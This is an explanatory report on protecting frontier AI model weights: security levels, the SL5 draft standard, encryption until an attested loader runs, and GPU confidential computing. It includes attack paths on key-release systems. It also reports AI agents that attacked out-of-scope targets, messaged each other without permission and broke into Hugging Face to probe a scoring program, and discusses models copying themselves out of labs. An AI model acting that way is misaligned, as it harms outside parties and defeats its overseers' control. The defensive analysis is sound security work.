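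Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers while he was building ties with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice. His case did not involve weights, but it shows that a frontier AI company can employ an insider of the kind in OC3. It also shows a weakness in defences that rely on the size of the weights, because someone can send documents this small unnoticed over a connection too slow for terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of such know-how and has its own list of 44 attack vectors.

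None of these is a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's closed weights. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a lab might not notice a copy, and neither the lab nor the thief would have much reason to announce it.

### When the attacker is an AI

RAND classifies attackers by their money, people and expertise. AI can supply some of the expertise, so a criminal group may now be capable of attacks that the experts thought beyond it in 2024. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen poorly resourced attackers. He also thinks these attackers will adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate each tool, get it approved and install it on critical systems.

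The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied such attacks on simulated systems. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, switched off. Without being asked, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

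The classifiers were off in this test, so the result is more relevant to someone with a stolen copy of the model, which would come without them, than to an ordinary customer. One theft could therefore make the next easier. However, success in a simulation doesn't show that the model could defeat a lab with SL3 or SL4 defences, and the 29.2% rate is for one kind of attack.

Astra also attacked targets that it had no instructions to attack, which matters if such a model is working inside a lab. Two months earlier, OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been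 exchanging messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

By that account, the agents were not trying to steal weights. But the attack began inside a frontier lab, in an environment the lab meant to seal, and it reached another company. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If a lab can take a week to recognise an attack by its own agents, it can't count on noticing an exfiltration while it is happening.

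Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab's systems, as a distinct kind of insider. They expect most defences against states to work against such models too, and leave specific measures to later drafts. This seems right for hardware limits on outgoing data, which apply to any sender. It is less clear for personnel security, because background checks and protecting staff from extortion do nothing to stop a model, and requiring two people to approve an action helps only if they understand the model's proposed action.

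### What the top level would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that many of the tools it requires still had to be developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025, is trying to work out what is missing. Its members include security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard, version 0.1, which is dated March 2026 and came out in May.

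The standard is designed for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab might get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Internal use makes the model easier to protect, because it doesn't have to serve millions of strangers. The standard covers the weights of designated models, the research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. It is meant to prevent sabotage and loss of access as well as theft.

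The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It takes almost all of them from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, and adds what SL5 requires. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a lab would need many others, according to the draft.

The design centres on the Weight Enclave, a group of machines in a single building that can work directly with the weights. The enclave sits inside a larger research network with no connection to the Internet. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclave, so researchers can't experiment there by typing in commands. They and their AI agents can try out new code more freely in the larger network, inside confined environments without direct access to the weights.

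Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. At one megabyte per second, copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about 23 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years. The slower connection could still carry roughly 2,000 tokens per second, enough for dozens of users at a time but not for a public service. The limit works even if nobody detects the theft, provided the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a specific rate limit.

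The limit would also prevent the large network transfers that are common between buildings. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, and anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A lab that wanted to train one model across several sites would have to do it very differently, such as by exchanging updates once a day by courier, or give up the idea. The paper calls this an open question and asks for alternatives.

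The requirements for buildings come mostly from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence:

- The secure zones generally have no windows, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.
- People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may go in without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
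- Metal racks around the enclave's machines must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because a spy could learn secrets from the signals that computers give off.
- Encrypted links between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

A lab can't meet some of the requirements on its own. The accelerators must protect the weights even from the server they are plugged into and from physical attack, which current products don't fully do. A private company also can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. The draft asks for interviews with the most trusted staff and their referees, and a new check every 13 months, but the authors doubt that this is enough against a state. All outside data must also be screened for material that could corrupt a model,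 although no reliable way of detecting it exists.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be late, since the draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The task force also says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

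### Cost, lost research speed and feasibility

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, doubts that companies will pay for this on their own. A lab bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in the model for use in a war, for example, the lab's peacetime profits would not fall. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

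Nevo therefore proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security services. The National Security Agency would help audit the labs' code, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to prove mathematically that critical software is correct. Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. The largest item is a set of highly secure data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners. He estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars.

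He argues that having the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since labs don't have to use the tools until they need them. This is plausible for research on better hardware or a pilot data centre, but it doesn't apply once a lab turns the protections on. Researchers who have to wait for approval of every program that uses the weights will run fewer experiments, and a lab confined to a single site may have to train a smaller model. Nobody has shown how much research a lab would lose, and Anthropic was recruiting an engineer partly to measure it.

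The experts in RAND's study had already argued about these drawbacks. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless far fewer people have access, perhaps only the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. RAND thinks better interfaces could ease the conflict over access.

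The labs' support for SL5 is also hard to judge. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but add that contributing doesn't imply endorsing the whole draft. Nor does their advice commit either company to building the facilities or accepting the delays.

One way to reduce the cost is to protect finished models first. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. A lab could move a model into one if it discovers after training that the model is dangerous. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out an SL5 design of this kind, which divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Running a model is a narrower job than developing one, so there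 should be less code to check and fewer people who need access. The weights would still have to come from a training cluster, where a thief could copy them without attacking the data centre.

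## How can weights stay encrypted until an approved program loads them?

A lab can keep its weights encrypted everywhere except inside one small program, and release the key to that program only after verifying its identity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a design in their June 2025 paper. It is meant to prevent decryption even by an attacker who already controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) where the program runs, including the server that hosts the TEE, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

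Keeping weights encrypted until an approved program loads them protects only finished models in service. If the lab leaves an unencrypted copy on the training cluster or in a backup, a thief can steal that copy instead.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The small program is known as a loader. It decrypts the model, loads it onto the accelerators and passes users' questions to it. The whole procedure works like this:

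1. The lab encrypts the weights and the description of the architecture with a newly generated key.
2. It puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage, which needs less protection than the TEE.
3. The lab builds the loader and hashes it. It registers this measurement with its key management service (KMS), the system that holds encryption keys and decides who or what may use them.
4. Software on the cloud company's server starts the loader in a TEE. The loader can communicate with the outside world only through one predefined tunnel to that server.
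5. The loader copies in the encrypted files and generates a key pair for one-time use. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's measurement and the new public key.
6. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the tunnel and sends the attestation.
7. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with the registered one. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the one-time public key and sends it back.
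8. The loader recovers the key with its private key, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

The cloud company's server relays all this traffic but can't read it. Copying the attestation and sending it to the KMS doesn't help an attacker, because only the loader has the private key that decrypts the reply. If an attacker starts a different program in a TEE, the resulting attestation is genuine but has the wrong measurement.

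The loader contains no secrets, because anyone who obtains a copy could reverse-engineer it. The lab keeps each model's architecture in the encrypted files and writes a loader general enough to run many models, so it doesn't need to write a new loader and approve its measurement each time it releases a model. The accelerators must also be inside the protected boundary, which is harder than setting up a TEE on an ordinary processor.

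In their prototype on Microsoft's cloud, Bartock and colleagues split the checks among three services. An Intel service verifies the attestation and issues a token, a key broker compares the token with its policy, and a KMS applies a separate policy before giving the broker the key. A mistake in one policy therefore doesn't necessarily release the key. After running the model, the prototype clears it from memory. The model estimates a patient's diabetes risk from eight numbers, so the prototype shows that the sequence works but not how it performs with terabytes of weights.

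### One key inside another

A KMS is designed to protect short keys and is poorly suited to encrypting terabytes of data. Labs can instead use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first key.

Suppose a lab has a two-terabyte model. It generates a random 256-bit data encryption key and encrypts the weights with it. It sends this key, which is only 32 bytes long, to the KMS. The KMS encrypts, or "wraps", the data encryption key with a key encryption key that never leaves the KMS. The lab stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and deletes the unwrapped copy.

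When a loader starts, it sends the wrapped data key to the KMS along with its attestation. The KMS unwraps the data key and re-encrypts it with the loader's one-time public key. The loader then decrypts the two terabytes of weights itself, so the KMS only handles the 32-byte key.

The arrangement also makes the key encryption key easy to replace. The KMS unwraps each data key with the old key and wraps it with the new one, so nobody has to re-encrypt the weights. Replacing the key doesn't help if a thief already has a data key and a copy of the file it encrypts, because the data key will still open that copy. A lab can limit the damage by using a different data key for each model.

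A well-built KMS never reveals the key encryption key and only carries out operations with it on request. Reading the weights then depends on having permission from the KMS instead of knowing a key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Permissions are easier to manage and monitor, but the list of permissions becomes as valuable as the key.

### Splitting two terabytes into segments

The data key is used with an encryption method such as AES-GCM, a common choice that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention. AES-GCM combines AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, with a procedure called Galois/Counter Mode. It encrypts the data and produces a tag, a short value used to detect any change to the encrypted file.

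AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, AES-GCM encrypts a nonce (a number that the user must never use twice with the same key) together with a counter, and combines the result with the data:

keystream block = AES(key, nonce followed by counter)

encrypted block = data block XOR keystream block

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same keystream again restores the data.

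Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, which is NIST's specification of the method, uses a 32-bit counter. It has 2^32 possible values, two of which aren't available for data. One nonce can therefore cover at most

(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

This limit is 64 GiB less 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB. A two-terabyte file is 29.1 times the limit, so the lab has to split it into at least 30 segments and encrypt each with its own nonce. A 2 TiB file (2^41 bytes) needs at least 33 segments rather than 32, because each segment must be at least 32 bytes smaller than 64 GiB.

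A real system would probably use much smaller segments. The loader can't safely use any part of a segment until it has checked the whole segment's tag, and waiting for 68 GB at a time would be awkward. Smaller segments also let many processors share the work.

With AES-GCM, the lab can attach unencrypted data that the tag also covers, such as the model's version, the segment's number and the total number of segments. If the loader doesn't check this data, an attacker who controls the storage might be able to drop the last segment or replace a segment with one from an older version. The loader might not detect the change, because every segment it reads would still have a valid tag.

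### Why a nonce must never repeat

Suppose the keystream begins with 1100. The weights of model A begin with 1010, so the encrypted file begins with 0110. The lab then uses the same key and nonce to encrypt model B, whose weights begin with 0011. The keystream is the same, so the second encrypted file begins with 1111.

A thief who has both encrypted files can XOR them and get 1001, which is also the XOR of the two sets of weights, because the keystream cancels out. If the lab has published model A's weights, the thief can use them to recover B's without learning the key.

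A repeated nonce also ruins the protection against tampering. Dworkin warns that an attacker could probably work out a secret value used to make the tags and forge new ones. If the attacker also knows the original data, they can replace it with anything of the same length. A lab's loader could then accept sabotaged weights. Dworkin calls the uniqueness of nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key" and limits the chance of a repeat to at most one in 2^32.

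The simplest way to meet this rule is to generate a new data key for each version of a model and number the segments from 1. Random nonces also work, but then Dworkin limits each key to 2^32 encryptions. That is ample for 30 large segments, but a system that encrypts in 4,096-byte pieces would use about 488 million nonces on a two-terabyte model and pass the limit on the ninth such model under the same key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's warning about reusing keys for large files is therefore realistic, though larger pieces would take longer to reach the limit.

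Software can also repeat a keystream within a single file if it keeps encrypting past the 64 GiB limit, because the 32-bit counter returns to its earlier values. The program might give no warning, and the output would still look random. A change entitled *cipher* adds a check for this limit to the GnuTLS encryption library, so developers can't assume that every version of every library enforces it.

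With one alternative, AES-GCM-SIV, repeating a nonce reveals only whether the two messages are identical. The IRTF, an Internet research body, suggests considering it where several machines encrypt data and can't guarantee different nonces. It decrypts within 5% of the speed of AES-GCM for messages of several kilobytes, and encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed. That suits weights fairly well, since a lab encrypts a model once and decrypts it whenever a server starts.

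NIST decided in 2024 to revise its 2007 standard and stop supporting tags shorter than 96 bits. It later asked for comments on new variants for applications that encrypt very large amounts of data.

### Where to put the key management service

The encryption can be sound and the thief can still get the key by asking for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS:

| Location of the KMS | Main advantage | What remains exposed |
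|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's KMS, in the lab's account | It is convenient and may already support attestation checks | The cloud company, or someone who takes over the lab's administrator account, can gain use of the key |
| A machine the lab controls | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the KMS policy | Requests cross an outside network, and the lab must protect the keys and check attestations itself |
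| Inside the loader's TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The lab must still build a secure KMS, and the TEE may have no permanent storage |

A cloud company's key management service (KMS) can fail to protect the weights if an attacker takes over an administrator account. For example, an attacker who controls the administrator account of a lab that uses Amazon's cloud could find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identify the key that protects them in Amazon's KMS. The policy allows only the approved loader to use the key, but an administrator can edit the policy. The attacker could add permission for themselves and decrypt the weights.

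In practice, anyone who can edit the policy can read the weights without breaking into the TEE, forging an attestation or finding a flaw in AES. A lab that restricts who may decrypt but lets dozens of administrators edit the policy has gained very little.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic think that running the KMS on the lab's own machine eliminates the risk of such edits, but an insider who administers that machine may be able to change its rules. The lab would therefore still need several people to approve each change.

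Putting the KMS inside the TEE gives the strongest protection but makes the key easier to lose. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage. A lab could keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but a power failure could then destroy the only copy.

In all three places, the lab should log every use of the key. For an especially dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a loader needs the key. This seems practical for a model that a few researchers use occasionally, but it would be harder for a public service whose servers start and stop throughout the day.

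### Matching the loader to its source code

The KMS checks only the loader's hash, so someone has to read the source code to check that the loader never saves the decrypted weights or sends them out through the tunnel. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, everyone with a secret in the TEE should be able to check the code this way. The lab and the cloud company can share the code between themselves, or publish it so that users can also check what happens to their questions.

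The encrypted files contain the architecture, so the lab can publish the loader's code for users to inspect without revealing the model's design. Users still need to be sure that the loader limits what the hidden part of the system can do with their data.

The program that runs may differ from the source code that everyone has read. A compiler turns the source into a binary, the form that the computer runs, and the hash is calculated from the binary. An attacker who has broken into the build server can insert malicious code at this stage, so that the lab registers the hash of a loader with a backdoor even though the reviewers saw clean source code.

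A reproducible build turns the same source into exactly the same binary every time. The lab, the cloud company and an outside auditor can each build the loader on their own machines and compare the hashes. An attacker would have to corrupt every build in the same way to avoid detection. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, bundling it with the software it needs and packaging the result for the TEE. If a tool inserts the current time at any stage, the hashes won't match.

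If the parties can't do this, they can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or rely on a loader that a third party has built and checked. Both options require them to trust somebody's judgement more than comparing two hashes does.

Reproducible builds won't reveal malicious code that everyone has downloaded from the same place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino, who found that some tools for building Intel SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as little outside software as possible and auditing the rest.

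Large companies have had trouble making their builds reproducible. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs, and rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. The firm warned that changing a single instruction could be enough to create a backdoor. By the end of 2025, Meta had made only partial progress, and Apple's comparable service didn't have fully reproducible builds either.

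### Old loaders and careless policies

A loader that was safe to approve last year may not be safe now. Suppose a lab discovers that a malicious input can take control of version 1 of its loader. The lab fixes the bug in version 2 and updates all its servers, but forgets to remove version 1 from the KMS policy.

An attacker who controls one server can now restart version 1. The hardware produces a genuine attestation, the KMS finds an approved measurement and releases the key, and the attacker uses the known bug to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, the lab has to revoke a retired loader's access to the key. The lab then can't quickly go back to version 1 if version 2 is unreliable, so the engineers who keep the service running may want to delay revoking it.

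A policy can also be too loose from the start. The sample policy in Bartock and colleagues' prototype requires the attestation to come from Intel TDX, which encloses the virtual machine, but doesn't list a measurement. By that policy alone, the broker would accept any program in a genuine TDX machine, including one an attacker wrote to copy the model. The NIST draft also describes the policy as requiring up-to-date firmware and other security-critical components, but the setting that would enforce this is "false".

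This is a demonstration with sample data, and Bartock and colleagues warn against copying some of its shortcuts, such as keeping passwords in an unencrypted file. But the prototype's successful run shows why a lab has to test a key-release system with more than the right loader. It also has to try the wrong loader, an outdated one and one on an unpatched machine, and confirm that the KMS withholds the key from all three.

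Other mistakes give an attacker a way around the checks:

- If the KMS releases the key to a loader in debug mode, an attacker can watch the loader's memory and copy the weights.
- If the loader doesn't properly verify the identity of the KMS, an attacker on the server can impersonate the KMS and interfere with the exchange.
- If the verifier accepts old attestations, an attacker can keep using one. Trail of Bits found this flaw in Meta's system. Someone who physically extracted a key from one machine could have gone on impersonating it with the old attestation. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

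### RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5

RAND attaches conditions to its call for confidential computing. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its report, an SL4 or SL5 system has to meet three:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored confidentially within the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit makes sure that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload needs them.

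These requirements are stricter than the basic design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that requiring the key to stay in the TEE effectively requires putting the KMS there too. A lab that uses its cloud company's KMS, the most convenient choice, would therefore fall short of SL4 even if it did everything else correctly. Meeting the requirement for physical protection depends on the hardware, and vendors often exclude determined physical attacks from the protection they promise for current products.

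Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote the RAND report. Irregular is therefore well placed to interpret the conditions, but its paper isn't independent support for RAND's view. Irregular also notes that RAND recommends the technology "when available", so a lab could argue that suitable hardware doesn't exist yet.

### What companies have deployed

Companies already run AI models in TEEs for millions of people, but mostly to hide users' data rather than the weights. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In 2025, Meta launched Private Processing for WhatsApp, and in November Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs on its own TPU accelerators. All three companies say even they can't read what users send.

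In the services from Apple, Meta and Google, the user's device checks the server's attestation before it sends anything, while in a system that hides weights, the model owner's KMS checks it before releasing a key. The same TEE can protect both users' questions and the weights, but a company could keep the questions private and still leave the model unencrypted on the server's disk. These services are evidence that companies can run attested inference on a large scale, but not that they keep their weights encrypted until an approved program loads them.

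Smaller projects also concentrate on users' data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford group's prototype, in which a user's computer and a TEE agree on a new key for each chat. The group wrote its own code because it found no existing tool that protected the whole path from a laptop to a cloud GPU. Google Cloud now offers developers a toolkit for encrypting prompts so that only an attested server can read them.

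The AI company Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel Trust Authority verifies the server, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere's own check. When the server uses an Intel processor, however, customers rely on Intel for both the hardware and the verification.

Products for hiding weights are aimed at companies that want to run a model on someone else's machines. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator of the machines may start the TEE and manage the network, but must not see unencrypted weights, model keys or the TEE's memory. The supplier of the confidential-computing software shouldn't see the keys either, unless its job is to release them.

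Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes putting the weights in an encrypted container image that can be decrypted only inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE). Companies already use container images to distribute software. This is a vendor's account of what its technology can do, so it isn't evidence that a frontier lab relies on it.

Anthropic wrote in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, that it was working on a system based on the design. Most of its inference software would stay outside the trusted part, so engineers could change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. The loader would look like an accelerator to the rest of the system.

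The loader would run only programs that a secure build server had signed after several engineers reviewed the code. This makes the build server a very attractive target. The attestation covers the loader, but an attacker who got a malicious program signed might be able to run it on the accelerator with access to the weights.

Anthropic's version also protects the weights less well against the cloud company than the full design does. The technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator wasn't well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. Its version would protect the weights better against Anthropic's own staff and hackers who broke into its inference servers than against insiders at a cloud company.

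That reliance has some basis. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers to prevent its own operators from gaining access, promises this in its service terms, and had the security company NCC Group review the design. But neither a review nor a contract makes memory unreadable to the operator. As Anthropic described it in June 2025, the system would not have met RAND's conditions for SL4.

Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what would come of it. It did not claim in the post or the paper that Claude already ran this way. In a later job posting for a Security Labs Engineer, Anthropic described confidential computing from training to deployment as an open question, which suggests that at least part of the work remained unsettled.

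In 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU. Neither that proposal nor its job postings show whether its models now run this way. In late 2025, OpenAI wrote that its long-term roadmap also included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI couldn't read them.

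## How far can processors and accelerators be trusted with decrypted weights?

Once the key management service (KMS) has released the key, the loader decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's CPU. But GPUs or other accelerators do most of the model's arithmetic, and each is a separate device with its own memory. Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that if the TEE covers only the CPU, an attacker who can read the GPU's memory can still take the weights.

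Decrypted weights are fairly easy to read from an ordinary GPU. Engineers debug GPUs with memory dumps and performance counters, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could use the same features to bypass the trusted execution environment (TEE). *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, found further problems in research prototypes that used GPUs without security hardware. Data was unencrypted in GPU memory, and many designs didn't clear the memory between programs. An attacker who cooled the memory chips might be able to read the data after a reset, which is known as a cold boot attack.

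### Two ways to extend the TEE

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them into its private memory, and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also turns off its debugging features and signs an attestation.

The safest version of this design gives the key only to the accelerator. The KMS checks the accelerator's attestation, and the CPU forwards encrypted files that it can't read, so the CPU doesn't need a TEE. In the other version, a program on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so that program has to run in a TEE too, and the lab has to trust both devices.

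In the second design, for accelerators without a TEE, the CPU's TEE takes exclusive control of the accelerator. Either CPU hardware or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can block all other access. Alternatively, the lab can treat a whole virtual machine and its accelerator as the protected area. The weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks. Protecting a whole virtual machine also means trusting its operating system, which gives an attacker more code to search for bugs.

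NVIDIA's GPUs have their own TEE, but it depends on the CPU's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, explains that the GPU's protection needs a virtual machine protected by a technology such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV. An attacker can therefore target the CPU instead of the GPU, as the best-known recent attack on the combined system did.

### From the CPU to the GPU's memory

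The weights travel from the CPU to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices plugged into its motherboard. Engineers commonly use PCIe analysers to record everything sent over this connection, so a lab can't assume that nobody is intercepting the weights.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA protects the transfer. When the protected virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it and the firmware in the GPU agree on a session key. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a connection that others can read. The virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation before it runs any program on the GPU. A block of weights then moves in three steps:

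1. The driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach.
2. The GPU copies the encrypted block over PCIe.
3. The GPU checks the block's tag, decrypts it and puts it in a protected part of its own memory.

The host's operating system can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only encrypted data. Each message has a new nonce, so sending the same data twice produces different ciphertexts. The driver and the GPU count the messages separately. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the next nonce, and the attack fails because the authentication tag doesn't match.

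Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the CPU's TEE can include a GPU, which can then read protected memory directly over a PCIe link that the hardware encrypts. This is faster, but the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

After the transfer, the weights are no longer encrypted. Jang notes that the H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with confidential computing, controls access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it while running. The risk is limited because the memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't insert a device underneath it as they could with a memory module on the motherboard. But someone with the equipment to open the package and probe the chips would find unencrypted weights.

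The GPU also restricts maintenance access in confidential mode. It disables a common debugging port and its performance counters, and the server's remote-management computer can read little beyond the GPU's health. Programmers need the counters to make their software faster, so NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A lab's KMS should not release real weights to a GPU in that mode.

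According to Jang, the H100 still leaves certain control messages unencrypted, and the timing of memory transfers could reveal something about the workload. Outsiders have trouble judging how serious this is. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who studied NVIDIA's system at IBM Research and Ohio State University, say that proprietary components and undocumented functions make it hard to verify the company's security claims.

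### From one H100 to a rack of 72 GPUs

According to Jang (2025), in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, NVIDIA shipped confidential computing on the H100 in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. Since then, the company has mainly extended it to more GPUs and the links between them.

| Hardware | GPUs protected together | CPU–GPU link | GPU–GPU link |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
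| H100 and H200, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. Even the later eight-GPU mode covers less than a third of those. A lab could connect several protected virtual machines and encrypt the traffic between them in software, but NVIDIA's own protection would not extend beyond each group of GPUs.

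The eight GPUs in the group exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In its announcement of this mode, NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results during inference, but software can also copy weights from one GPU to another. Someone who could tap the connection inside the server might therefore record some of the weights.

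Blackwell fixed this by encrypting NVLink. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and is the first platform to provide confidential computing at this scale. A trillion-weight model should fit in one such rack. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Vera Rubin had begun shipping, so labs are only starting to find out how well this works. The encryption VentureBeat describes also covers only the connections, and doesn't protect the chips at either end from someone who opens them.

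### Google, Amazon and AMD

Anthropic trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has made deals for AMD accelerators and a chip of its own. Jang argues that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they run. She reviewed the chipmakers' public documentation and found on-chip confidential computing described only in NVIDIA's.

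| Accelerator | Protection the maker documents | What Jang found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Root of trust and secure boot in the seventh generation; protected virtual machines on the CPU | Hardware memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's Nitro system; attestation of the software before it decrypts weights | Hardware memory encryption on the chip |
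| AMD Instinct | Encrypted and authenticated link to a TEE on an AMD CPU | A TEE on the GPU itself |

A Google representative told Jang at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that more demand might lead the company to add it to its roadmap. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" among the measures for its highest security level. Google's Private AI Compute service runs on TPUs, so it presumably relies on the CPU and the surrounding system to isolate them.

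"Memory encryption on the chip" is a slightly unfair test, since by Jang's account the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory during use either. The more important difference is that NVIDIA's GPU can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them itself and block the host from reading them. AMD's approach encrypts the link, but its GPU has no protected area when the weights arrive. Jang groups AMD's approach with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's second design.

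Amazon's approach may still work well against outside hackers. Amazon controls the server, the chip and the isolation system, and the lab can check the software before releasing the key. But the lab has to trust Amazon for all of this. A lab could also keep its most sensitive models on NVIDIA hardware, although this gets harder to enforce as the lab buys more kinds of chips and has to run each model wherever there is capacity.

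### How much speed it costs

The newest figures come from NVIDIA's own tests, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The company ran the same workload with confidential computing on and off, using a B300 system with Intel TDX. The model was Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights stored at one byte each. The table shows how much throughput fell with confidential computing on, measured in tokens per second per GPU.

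| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
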